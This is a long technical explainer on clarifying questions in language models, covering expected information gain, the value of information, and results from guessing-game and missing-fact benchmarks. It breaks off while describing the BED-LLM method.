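# Why language models ask poor clarifying questions: direct prompting and structured query selection

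## What makes a clarifying question informative

An assistant asks a clarifying question to obtain information that the user left out or left ambiguous. A language model that answers without asking must guess the missing information. Researchers call a request underspecified when its words fit several situations or wishes and the right response depends on which is the real one. Asking helps only if the answer narrows these possibilities, and some questions narrow them much more than others. Statisticians worked out how to measure this difference decades before today's language models.

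Rao and Daumé (2018) give a simple example in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. Someone on a forum for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, asks for help configuring environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. A helper could ask which version of Ubuntu the person has, and the answer would probably help. Asking for the make of the person's wifi card would almost certainly not help. The helper could also ask whether the person is running one exact release, with one exact kernel, on one type of processor. That question is relevant, but the likely answer is "no" or "I do not know", and either leaves nearly all the possible setups open.

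A hypothesis is one possible value of whatever the questioner is trying to find out, such as a diagnosis, a hidden object or what the user wants. A belief assigns a probability to each hypothesis that is still possible. Each answer updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of getting that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

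Direct prompting gives a language model the conversation so far and asks it to write the next question. Structured query selection generates several candidate questions, scores each by an explicit rule and asks the one that scores best. The candidates often come from the same model, so both methods can draw on the same knowledge. A directly prompted model may also weigh alternatives in its reasoning, but no outside rule compares them. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that language models still struggle to gather information adaptively, despite their knowledge and reasoning ability. Judging how well they do this requires a standard for a good question, and the usual one is expected information gain.

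### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose a user tells a support assistant that no web page will load on their laptop. The assistant can think of eight causes and has no reason to favour any of them. Four would cut off the whole household: the router has crashed, the router has lost its registration with the internet provider, the cable to the wall has come loose, or the provider has an outage. The other four would affect only the laptop: its Wi-Fi is off, its saved password is out of date, its network driver is faulty, or its VPN (a program that reroutes internet traffic) has the wrong settings.

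Entropy measures the uncertainty of such a belief in bits. Writing p(h) for the probability of hypothesis h, it is

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

With eight causes at 1/8 each, every term contributes 1/8 × 3, and the total is 3 bits. The entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely causes, 1 bit for two, and 0 when the cause is certain. A lopsided belief has less entropy than an even one over the same causes. If the assistant gave the crashed router 93% and the other seven causes 1% each, the entropy would be 0.56 bits.

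The expected information gain (EIG) of a question q is the average fall in entropy that its answer should bring:

EIG(q) = H(cause) − Σ P(a) H(cause | a)

Here a ranges over the possible answers, P(a) is the probability of each answer under the current belief, and H(cause | a) is the entropy left after that answer. Asking whether other devices in the house have the same trouble splits the eight causes into two groups of four. Either answer leaves 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit, the most any yes/no question can gain. Asking whether the laptop's Wi-Fi is off separates one cause from the other seven. A yes has only a 1/8 chance but identifies the cause and removes all 3 bits, while a no leaves seven causes, or 2.81 bits. On average, 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits remain, so the question gains 0.54 bits.

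This way of scoring an observation before making it goes back to the statistician Lindley, who applied Claude Shannon's measure of information to the choice of experiments in 1956. Lindley was considering experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley later made the idea part of a more general theory of choosing experiments by their expected usefulness, which first appeared in a 1972 review. That theory, called Bayesian experimental design, also applies to conversation if we treat the question as the experiment and the answer as its result.

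The same quantity has a second form, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, set beside the first:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σ p(h) H(answer | h)

The first term is the uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the assistant already knew the cause. The two forms agree because the joint entropy of cause and answer equals the entropy of the cause plus that of the answer given the cause, and also equals the entropy of the answer plus that of the cause given the answer. Setting these two sums equal and rearranging the terms turns one form into the other. The second form is often easier to compute, since a yes/no question has two answers however many causes there are.

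When each hypothesis determines the answer to a question, the information gain equals the uncertainty of the answer, because knowing the hypothesis would leave no uncertainty about the answer. Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018) restate this as a theorem in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*. They conclude that in such cases a questioner can skip the logarithms and ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. If the hypotheses are equally likely, that question is the one that comes closest to splitting them in half.

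The shortcut can fail when answers vary for reasons unrelated to the cause. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user first noticed the fault before or after noon, and each of the eight causes is equally likely to show up in the morning or the afternoon. The answer has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss, but it would still have one bit if the cause were known, so the question gains zero bits of information about the cause. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with a guessing game about a famous person, where asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains about 0.01 bits.

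EIG is an average over the possible answers. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that it is never negative, and is zero only when the answer is independent of the hypothesis, but that a particular answer can still increase uncertainty. In the earlier example with 93% on a crashed router, if the user reports that the router has not crashed, seven equally likely causes remain and the entropy rises from 0.56 to 2.81 bits. The question was still worth asking, because its EIG is 0.37 bits and the answer corrects an assistant that was nearly sure of the wrong cause.

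The score also depends entirely on the belief used to calculate it. If the true cause is a ninth one that nobody listed, or if the probabilities are badly wrong, the calculation still produces a score, but it can favour a useless question. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the method depends on how well the model matches reality, and that rougher rules can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

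### When the user may be wrong

Users make mistakes. Somebody who wants to find out whether other devices have the same trouble may check a phone that has quietly gone over to mobile data, and report that all is well. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, who study yes/no questions in a version of the board game Battleship, assume that every answer has a fixed probability ε of coming out wrong. The gain is then

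EIG = H₂(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H₂(ε)

where p is the probability, under the current belief, that the true answer is yes, and H₂(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The expression ε + (1 − 2ε)p is the chance of receiving a yes. It adds together the true yeses that came through, p(1 − ε), and the true noes that came out wrong, (1 − p)ε. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that error alone puts into the answer.

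For the question about other devices, p is one half. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance of a yes is still one half and the first term is still 1 bit, but H₂(0.1) is 0.47, so the gain drops to 0.53 bits. After a yes, the probability of each of the four household causes rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, while that of each of the four laptop causes falls to 2.5% rather than to zero. The entropy is then 2.47 bits, compared with 2 bits after an error-free answer.

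An error rate of one in ten thus removes nearly half the information. The four-against-four question then has a slightly smaller gain than the question about the laptop's Wi-Fi, which has a gain of 0.54 if the user can check the setting without error. An assistant may therefore do better with a question the user can answer reliably than with one that divides the causes more evenly. As ε approaches one half, the answer becomes random and the gain falls to zero.

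### Information that changes no decision

People usually want to know the cause of a fault so they can fix it, but the number of bits an answer provides is a poor guide to whether it will change the fix. Suppose earlier answers have left two equally likely causes, a crash and a lost registration, and restarting the router fixes both. Asking which light on the router is blinking might separate them perfectly and so gain a full bit. But the assistant would recommend a restart either way, so making the user go and check the light wouldn't help with the repair.

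The value of information captures what is missing here. It is the expected improvement in the final result from having an answer before acting:

Value(q) = Σ P(a) × (best expected result given a) − (best expected result with no answer)

The value of a question is how well the best action would do after each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus how well the best action would do without asking. This value cannot be negative, because the model can always ignore the answer. It is zero if the same action is best after every answer. If asking takes up the user's time or patience, that loss must also be subtracted, and asking can then be worse than not asking.

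The two measures can also rank questions differently at the start of a conversation. When all eight causes are possible and the user can try only one repair, restarting the router is the best choice because it works in two of the eight cases. Asking whether the Wi-Fi is off and asking whether the router has crashed each single out one cause, so each question gains 0.54 bits. The Wi-Fi question raises the chance that the first repair works from 25% to 37.5%, because in one case out of eight the user only has to switch the Wi-Fi on, and a restart works in two of the other seven. The crash question leaves the chance at 25%, because a restart is certain to work if the router has crashed but works in only one of the seven remaining cases if it hasn't. The question about other devices gains nearly twice as many bits as the Wi-Fi question but raises the chance to the same 37.5%.

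Nelson and colleagues prove something similar for the task of naming the right hypothesis in a single guess. When n hypotheses are equally likely and each one determines the answer to every question, any question whose answer is not already known raises the chance of a correct guess by exactly 1/n, whether it splits the hypotheses 50:50 or 1:99.

EIG remains useful, largely because it doesn't require a list of actions and payoffs, which an assistant often doesn't have. It is also a special case of the value of information. If the "action" is to state a probability for each hypothesis, and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the true one, then the value of an answer is its information gain. *Optimal experimental design* credits this argument to Bernardo (1979).

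Rao and Daumé took the value-based route for clarifying questions on forums. They ranked the candidate questions for a post by

Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

where U estimates how much more complete the post would be with answer a added to it. The formula omits the worth of the post as it stands, but that is the same for every question and does not affect the ranking. The candidates were questions that people had asked under the ten most similar posts in the data, the original post among them. Recurrent neural networks, a design older and far smaller than today's language models, supplied both the probabilities and the usefulness scores. Rao and Daumé drew on 77,097 posts from three StackExchange forums, each with a question and its answer.

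Rao and Daumé then tested the ranking on 500 posts, each judged by two experts. The top-ranked question was one that at least one expert had picked as the best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a network that had the same inputs but did no expected-value calculation, and 17.5% for random choice. The advantage over the other network was small, and once they removed the question somebody had actually asked from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant.

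The experts hardly agreed on the single best question. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15. It rose to 0.87 when one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other. So a post often has several good questions, and a test that accepts only one of them will count sensible choices as errors.

### Why the best next question may not begin the best sequence

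Most conversations have room for more than one question. Rainforth and colleagues show that the total expected information gain of a sequence of questions equals the sum of the expected gains of its steps. Choosing the question with the largest expected gain at every turn may not maximize that total, because each question also determines which questions will be worth asking afterwards.

If a questioner could ask about any grouping of the hypotheses, choosing the question with the largest gain each time would work as well as any other strategy. Three questions would narrow eight equally likely causes to four, then two, then one. But real questions are about features, which may not divide things so evenly. Nelson and colleagues construct a game with eight equally likely items, which could be divided in two in 127 ways, but the player may ask only 11 yes/no questions. One question splits the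 items 4:4 and has the highest gain, 1 bit, but the best available follow-up splits the remaining four 3:1. Another opening question splits the items 3:5 and gains slightly less, 0.95 bits, but if the answer leaves the group of five, the player can then ask a question that splits them 2:3.

After the 4:4 split, finding the four items in each group takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 further questions, or 9 in total. The two groups therefore take 18, and counting the opening question once for each of the eight items brings the total to 26, or 3.25 per item. After the 3:5 split, finding all the items takes 5 further questions in the group of three and 12 in the group of five. The opening question again adds 8, for a total of 25, or 3.125 per item.

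A loss of an eighth of a question is small. The paper proves that with fewer than eight items, the one-step rule always finds a best opening question. It also tests the rule on about a million randomly generated games with up to 18 items. In the hardest condition, with 18 items and features that overlapped and varied in how common they were, the rule picked a wrong opening question in 10% of games. That figure doesn't measure how many extra questions each wrong opening led to. The known guarantee is weak, since the one-step rule may need up to ln n + 1 times as many questions as the best plan for n items, or 5.6 times as many for 100 items.

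Finding the best complete plan is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. A common compromise is look-ahead, which scores a question by what it makes possible over several later turns. In the eight-item game, looking two questions ahead is enough to find a best first question.

People do not seem to plan much beyond the next question either. In *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* (2019), Meder, Nelson and colleagues gave 151 children and 101 adults a guessing game that rewarded planning. The children and adults were equally efficient and equally short-sighted, mostly choosing the question that looked best for the next step.

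How much this matters for an assistant depends on the task. Kriz and colleagues point to situations in which a step that gains little information now is needed to gain more later. The faulty connection could easily become one of these. The make of the router may be unrelated to which of the eight causes is at work, in which case asking for it has an EIG of zero. But the assistant may need to know the make before it can ask about a particular warning light, and the answer to that question might divide the causes in half.

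## Measuring the questions that prompted models ask

Researchers can measure how useful each of a model's questions is in a guessing game, because they know the hidden object and can work out how far each answer narrows the search. Puzzles with a deleted fact are simpler to score, because a question either recovers the fact or doesn't. Most of these studies use direct prompting.

### Guessing games

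In 20 Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Twenty questions that each halve the possibilities could distinguish about a million objects, so a good questioner has room for mistakes. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2023) used the game in *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*. They arranged the candidate objects in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about how things relate, and calculated the EIG of ChatGPT's questions. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) write in *GuessingGame* that this study showed that models identify objects better when a prompt guides them to reason about features, and that Zhang and colleagues improved a model's play through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, object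 that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5-turbo and did not examine whether written-out reasoning would help it.

Hutson and colleagues use a version of 20 Questions in which the questioner gets no list of candidates and may ask questions of any form, such as what the object is made of. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B asks the questions, a second is given the object and answers, and a third checks that each question follows the rules. Each condition includes one game for each of 858 everyday objects, and a game fails after 50 turns.

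When prompted directly, Llama found the object in 39.4% of games, taking 23.3 questions on average in those games. About 94% of its questions were yes/no questions, although it wasn't required to use that format. It also tended to get stuck on one theme, for example asking whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany.

When the checker refused two questions of the same type in a row (two about location, for instance), the success rate rose substantially, to 80.0%, and the average successful game took 12.6 questions. When the checker allowed only open-ended questions and direct guesses, the rate reached 97.4%, with an average of 8.3 questions. Some of this second improvement must come from fuller answers, because an open-ended answer can carry far more than the one bit that a yes or no can. The rule against repetition didn't require open-ended questions, so the improvement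 it produced is clearer evidence that the model could ask better questions than the ones it chose unaided.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite started from higher success rates and also improved when they had to ask open-ended questions, GPT-4o from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini from 74.1% to 87.3%. For comparison, four people played 40 games each. Two of the paper's authors succeeded in 96.3% of their games, and two volunteers succeeded in 88.8%.

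Without a list of objects, Hutson and colleagues could not calculate an ordinary belief over hypotheses. They tracked a belief over properties instead, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". After every answer, another model names the properties that the answer bears on and gives each a score r between −1 and 1, with a negative score counting as support for the opposite property. The update multiplies a property's weight by eʳ and rescales all the weights to add up to one. The information gain is

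IG = Σ b′(c) log (b′(c) / b(c))

where b(c) and b′(c) are the weights of property c before and after the answer. Unlike EIG, this uses the answer that actually came, and it measures how far the belief moved rather than how much uncertainty remains.

The formula also favours new properties. When nobody has mentioned a property before, the calculation uses 10⁻¹² for the missing b(c). A property that goes from nothing to a fifth of the belief therefore adds 5.2 to the score, while one that doubles from a tenth to a fifth adds 0.14. Bringing up new properties is sensible in this game, but it is not quite the same as narrowing the possibilities.

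With that reservation, the measure predicted success well. When a question was one standard deviation more informative, the expected game length was 43% shorter. For a second measure, which counted how many objects in the public knowledge graph ConceptNet still fitted the answers, the reduction was 19%. Both figures are associations, and an object that is easy to describe can produce informative answers and a short game regardless of the questioner's skill.

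Pedrozo and colleagues returned to yes/no questions and a closed list, which makes the arithmetic exact. The target is one of the world's 40 most populous cities, so the questioner starts with log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, of uncertainty. After each answer another model strikes out the cities that no longer fit, and the gain is the fall in the entropy of those left. Every questioner played 120 games of up to 30 turns in each condition. In one condition it could see the remaining cities, and in the other it had only the conversation. These are the results when it could not see the list:

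| Questioner | Written-out reasoning | Games won | Bits per turn | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 81% | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 8% | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | yes | 94% | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3 30B | no | 10% | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3 30B | yes | 93% | 0.42 | 5.11 |

Reasoning greatly improved the Qwen models' results, but the last column suggests that better questions may not fully explain the improvement. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B still collected 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which on average leaves little more than one city, yet it won only 8% of its games. It had mostly obtained the information it needed but failed to name the city. Its gain per turn is low mainly because it spread those bits over nearly 30 turns.

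When Qwen3 30B could reason and see the list of cities, it won every game, taking 7.1 turns on average. Questions that split the remaining cities as evenly as possible would isolate one of 40 in 5.4 questions on average, and the player usually needs another turn to name it, so better questions could not have shortened the games much.

Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at the questions that the Qwen models considered but didn't ask. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract these from the written reasoning, then calculated how many bits of information each would have gained. The models asked the best of their candidate questions in only 19% to 36% of turns. When Qwen3 30B couldn't see the list, the questions it asked gained 0.43 bits on average, while the best ones it had considered would have gained 0.88.

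The comparison relies on hindsight, so finding a better question among the candidates is a less direct argument for structured query selection than it first appears. When the models could see the list, Qwen3 30B's best candidates averaged 1.40 bits, but no yes/no question can have an EIG above one bit. The calculation must therefore have used the answer that each question would actually have received. For example, asking whether the city is one of four out of 40 has an EIG of 0.47 bits, but gains 3.32 bits if the answer is yes. Even a questioner with perfect judgement would often fall short of the luckiest candidate. Scoring the same candidates by EIG would be a fairer test.

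### Puzzles with one missing fact

When a user leaves something out, it is often one particular thing, and the assistant has to notice which. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that are each missing exactly one necessary fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The model should ask how many she had at the start. Asking how many she ate would be useless because the problem includes that number.

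Li and colleagues write each problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target variable. In the Janet problem, the rule is y = x₀ − x₁, the known value is x₁ = 1, and the target is y. A problem is underspecified if the rules and known values don't determine the target. A variable is sufficient if learning its value would determine the target, whatever that value turned out to be. A question about a sufficient variable has the highest possible information gain, because the answer removes all uncertainty about the target. The model chooses from a list of questions, so nobody has to judge its wording.

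This definition deliberately leaves out ambiguity, in which a request has several readings. Janet's problem has one clear reading and lacks a number.

The test has four sets of problems. Two contain school mathematics, one as word problems and the other as equations. The third contains logic puzzles about a woman called Alice, with rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and asks which of her traits the model needs to know. The fourth asks for the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks but gives only part of the starting position. Li and colleagues tested models that were at or near the frontier in late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Their accuracy was above 80% on the mathematics problems but below 50% on the logic and block problems.

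Mathematics problems in *QuestBench* offered 3.5 choices on average, logic puzzles about 38 and planning problems 46, so a random guess was far more likely to succeed in mathematics. Models struggled to find the right question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts, so the low scores were not just a failure to reason about the rules. In the planning problems, they also tended to pick a question when they could have answered "not sure".

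To find the missing fact, the model has to search backward from the target. It finds the rules that lead to the target, checks which of their conditions are unknown, and repeats this for those conditions. Accuracy depended more on the depth of this search in the logic puzzles than in the blocks planning problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have been doing something like backward search in the logic puzzles and something else in the planning problems.

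Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, let the model write its own question. They took trivia questions that require several facts and deleted one. In one example, the text says that Roger Egeberg served in the Nixon administration, and the task is to name the years that president was in office. A person asked when Nixon had been president, but GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, which the text already stated.

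Their test, HotpotQA-FLM, judges a question by its consequences. A small language model, Flan-T5-Base, replies with one fact from a pool that contains the deleted fact, the facts already given and about 39 irrelevant ones. Another copy of Flan-T5-Base then attempts the trivia question with that reply added to the text. The score is the share of the lost performance that the reply restores:

recovery = 100 × (score with reply − score without) / (score with all facts − score without)

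On 400 examples, GPT-4o's questions recovered 46.2% and human questions 84.4%. Toles and colleagues say that GPT-4o recovers 48% of the missing information that people do, but these two scores give a ratio of about 55%. One of the authors, who knew exactly how the test worked, wrote all the human questions, so they show what a well-prepared person can do rather than what people usually do.

The answerer, Flan-T5, also distorts the scores. A dummy program that repeated the trivia question recovered 29.6%, probably because Flan-T5 favoured facts that shared words with the question. Llama 3 8B recovered only 11.8% on the same examples. It recovered 26.9% on the full set of 7,404 examples, and Toles and colleagues raised this to 37.2% by training it on the questions it had asked that brought back the deleted fact.

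### When several facts are missing

When a problem lacks two or three facts, the model has to decide what to ask and when to stop. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the puzzles of Li and colleagues to such cases. Its test suite, MT-InfoSeek, appeared in August 2026 and contains 9,006 tasks drawn from logic, mathematics, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and 20 Questions.

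The suite depends on the idea of a minimal sufficient set. A set of unknown facts is sufficient if learning all of them would settle the answer, whatever they turned out to be, and minimal if no smaller set would do. The number of facts in a minimal sufficient set, k, measures how much is missing. Suppose a hidden animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify it, but no two of these facts always will, so k is three.

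Identifying a particular animal may take fewer questions. For the shark, a yes about gills is enough. The turtle needs all three facts, because having no gills rules out the shark, laying eggs rules out the dolphin, and having no feathers rules out the penguin. Huang and colleagues give the penguin as the case that needs all three, but a yes about feathers would identify it at once. k therefore describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues test each model on every possible target in a problem, so that it can't do well by always guessing the most likely one.

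They also score the questions separately from the final answer. Their main measure, final sufficiency, records whether the facts the model collected determine the answer, even if the model then gets it wrong. Final answers alone can overstate how well a model asks questions. On the medical benchmark MediQ, a Qwen3 30B model chose the right option in 58% to 69% of cases from the incomplete opening information, without asking anything.

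The models usually detected that something was missing, classifying only 0.6% of the logic puzzles as complete. They were less accurate at judging how much was missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of the puzzles with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

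Naming the missing facts was even harder for the models. When they could choose up to four facts at once and were not told how many they needed, none picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling them the number helped only modestly. With two facts missing, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 22.0% to 34.5%.

Exact matching is a strict test, though. The prompt asked for the most informative combination, not the smallest, but one unnecessary fact made a choice wrong, even though a user might not mind one extra question. When one fact was missing and the model wasn't told how many were, GPT-5 included the right fact 64.5% of the time but chose it alone only 31.0% of the time. Most of the puzzles also have several minimal sets, so Huang and colleagues designated one as correct and disallowed the others. When they redrew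 the designated sets, most of the changes in models' conversational performance were no larger than those from rerunning the same test.

Models did much better when they could ask one question at a time and see the answer before choosing the next question. GPT-5 ended with enough information in 95.5% of the logic puzzles with three missing facts, after an average of 4.7 turns. Other models stopped too soon. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, took an average of 3.2 turns and ended with enough information in only 38.0% of the same puzzles.

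Gemini still gave the right answer in 69.8% of them, and it may have done so partly by guessing. Each answer is either true or false, so a model that was always right when it had enough information and guessed at random when it didn't would score 69%. Comparing only the two models' answers would have missed most of the gap between them.

Their order reversed in a set of gene-regulation tasks, where the model must work out which stable pattern a network of genes will settle into and can ask whether particular genes are active at the start. When the starting states of four necessary genes were unknown, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information in 90.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 62.8%. In the mathematics problems, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded almost every time, even with four missing numbers. How well a model asks questions seems to depend heavily on how hard it is to trace which facts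 matter.

A poor first question did little harm. Huang and colleagues compared logic conversations in which the model's first question asked for a necessary fact with those in which only its second question did. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. Continuing to ask questions mattered more, especially when more facts were missing.

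One experiment tested whether early stopping could be fixed by rejecting any answer that a model gave before it had asked as many questions as there were missing facts. With three facts missing, this raised final sufficiency from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3 30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for Qwen3 4B. GPT-5-mini, already at 85.8%, barely changed. Because each rejection signaled to the model that it didn't know enough, the experiment shows that some models can go on to ask useful questions after a correction, but not that they can judge for themselves when to stop.

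### The order of questions on clinical pathways

In a medical guideline, an early finding often determines which later ones are relevant, whereas the facts in a logic puzzle can arrive in any order. For a patient with pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Huang and colleagues took 59 diagnostic decision trees, mostly from a medical textbook, and hid the last one to four findings on a path through a tree. The model had to ask for the hidden findings using a list of permitted questions, which also included irrelevant ones from other guidelines, and then choose a recommendation.

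Even when GPT-5-mini asked for every necessary finding, it was more often right if it asked in the guideline's order. With three findings hidden, it chose the right recommendation in 82.0% of cases when it asked for all three in that order and 61.7% when it asked for all three in another order, with about 60 cases in each group. When it missed at least one finding, it chose correctly in 52.9% of cases with the order right and 25.8% with the order wrong.

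A perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. An awkward order may have made the facts harder for the model to use, or difficult cases may have led to both an awkward order and a wrong recommendation. Huang and colleagues did not assign the order, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Knowing the guideline also mattered. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini all 59 decision trees, its accuracy on cases with three hidden findings rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. When it collected every hidden finding, it was right 97.9% of the time with the correct order and 93.3% with the wrong one, although the second group had only 15 cases.

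### Poor questions or poor use of the answers

A questioner can fail because it asked poor questions or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good answers. Huang and colleagues used 20 Questions to separate the two. After each game, they calculated every question's EIG and divided it by the remaining entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty that the question was expected to remove. They based the calculation on a pool of candidates that the questioner never saw. For games about common animals, places, foods and objects, the pool had 405 candidates. As a check, they showed a person 200 pairs of questions without the scores, and that person preferred the higher-scoring question in 76.5% of the pairs.

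More informative questions generally went with more correct guesses, but there were clear exceptions. In the games about common things, with GPT-5-mini as the answerer, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini asked almost equally informative questions (average scores of 20.5% and 20.3%), but GPT-5 identified 54.1% of the targets and GPT-5-mini only 42.3%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less informative questions, with an average score of 17.7%, but identified 47.7% of the targets, more than GPT-5-mini.

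The transfer test measures how well models use the answers. Huang and colleagues gave the same finished dialogues to different models, which then had to name the hidden thing. Stronger models named it more reliably, and the quality of the questions could not explain the difference because all the models read the same questions and answers. Some failures must therefore have come from questioners that had gathered useful evidence but could not combine it. In one failed game, Qwen3 4B had learned that the target was something like a bear, but it went back to candidates that didn't fit the earlier answers and guessed wrong.

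The test can't show exactly how much each cause contributes to the failures, because a stronger model may succeed by reasoning better about the answers or by knowing more about the objects. It also doesn't rule out poor questions as a cause. In most games, uncertainty fell quickly at the start and then levelled off, as the models found the right general area but struggled to tell apart the similar objects within it.

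Poor questions were the main problem in the logic puzzles. When Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing facts, the open-weight models they tested solved between 80% and 100% of the puzzles. A method that improved only the choice of question could help a lot with those puzzles. But some failures in 20 Questions would remain, as would those in the city games where Qwen3 8B had nearly all the information but couldn't name the city.

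### From puzzles to assistants

An advantage of the artificial setting is that a puzzle's rules determine whether a question can help. A wrong choice is therefore an error, whereas with Rao and Daumé's forum posts it could be a difference of taste. The model also has all the rules, and the answerer never makes a mistake, so if the model misses the necessary fact, an unhelpful user can't be the explanation.

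Success on these puzzles is weaker evidence of how well a model would work as an assistant. Every problem in the logic, mathematics and gene sets has a gap that the permitted questions can fill. A real user may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question, or may have left out something that no list of permitted questions covers. Huang and colleagues also treat every question as equally burdensome, although asking a patient about a symptom is much less of a burden than asking for a scan. GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information in 81.5% of the logic puzzles with three missing facts. The main measure doesn't penalize this, but a user might well find it annoying.

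These results may also not apply to newer models. GPT-4o's weak questions in 2025 are little evidence of how well its successors ask questions, and stronger models have come out since Huang and colleagues ran their tests. It is also risky to assume that a generally more capable model will ask better questions on every task, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed widely and which one did better depended on the task.

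In the logic and gene tasks, the prompts included a warning that the model's information was insufficient, which a user wouldn't give. Huang and colleagues removed this warning for four models. In the logic puzzles, the final sufficiency of Qwen3 4B fell by 14 percentage points, while the other three models showed no measurable change. In the gene tasks, all three smaller open-weight models got worse, with Qwen3 30B losing nearly 14 points, while GPT-5-mini did about as well without the warning.

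## Scoring candidate questions before asking one

In the city game, the Qwen models often considered better questions than the ones they asked, but Pedrozo and colleagues needed the real answers to tell which were better, and a questioner has to choose before it hears the answer. BED-LLM, a form of structured query selection, uses an existing language model without retraining it and scores candidate questions before asking one. Choudhury and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They compared it with direct prompting and with versions of BED-LLM that each had one part changed, so their results help show what goes wrong when a model simply writes its next question.

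### Choosing the most even split

Most earlier methods of this kind looked for the question that would divide the hypotheses most evenly. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) used this idea to help GPT-4 find out which product a shopper wanted.

An example with six phone cases illustrates the problem. Five are plastic and one is leather; five fit an iPhone and one fits an Android phone; two are green, two are red, one is blue and one is purple. When prompted directly, GPT-4 asked whether the shopper wanted plastic, then whether the case was for an iPhone, then separately whether it was blue, green or red. It took five questions to identify the purple case, which is no better than going through the products one by one.

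Three questions are always enough to identify the case. Asking first about green separates two cases from four and gains 0.92 bits, while asking first about plastic separates one from five and gains 0.65 bits. If the case is green, asking about the material identifies it. If it isn't, asking about red leaves two cases whether the answer is yes or no, and one more question tells them apart.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' method has GPT-4 list possible questions and considers eight of them. For each question and product, GPT-4 predicts whether a shopper who wanted that product would say yes or no. The method then asks the shopper the question that is expected to leave the least entropy, and rules out the products whose predicted answer differs from the shopper's reply. The remaining products are equally likely and each has one definite predicted answer, so the shortcut from the first section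 applies, and the question with the highest EIG is the one that splits the products most evenly.

They considered a second score, the average distance an answer should move the belief. When this average is taken over the possible answers before asking, it equals the EIG, so both scores pick the same question. Hutson and colleagues measured something similar in their guessing game, but after receiving the answer.

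The test had 150 shopping tasks, each with ten real products of one type, such as HDMI cables or hair serums. From the second question on, the method was more likely to return the right product than GPT-4 prompted either directly or to think before each question. It did better after three questions than the other two did after four.

The set-up suited the method, though, because GPT-4 also played the shopper, with the same prompt that the method used to predict the shopper's answers. The prompt told GPT-4 to say no about any feature that the product description didn't mention. The predictions were therefore almost certain to be right, so the experiment didn't really test the assumption that each product determines the answer.

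Choudhury and colleagues count several later methods, including active task disambiguation, as variants of the same rule. Asking a model for even splits can produce odd questions. *Game of Thought* (2026), which mainly used GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B, describes questions such as whether the item's name begins with a letter from A to M. Such a question may halve the list, but a person might have trouble answering it.

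### How BED-LLM chooses a question

In 20 Questions, BED-LLM is given only a category, such as animals, and no list of possible targets, so the model has to generate the hypotheses itself. It is prompted to produce a batch at once and to vary them along features that the answers so far haven't settled. The goal is to have at least 15.

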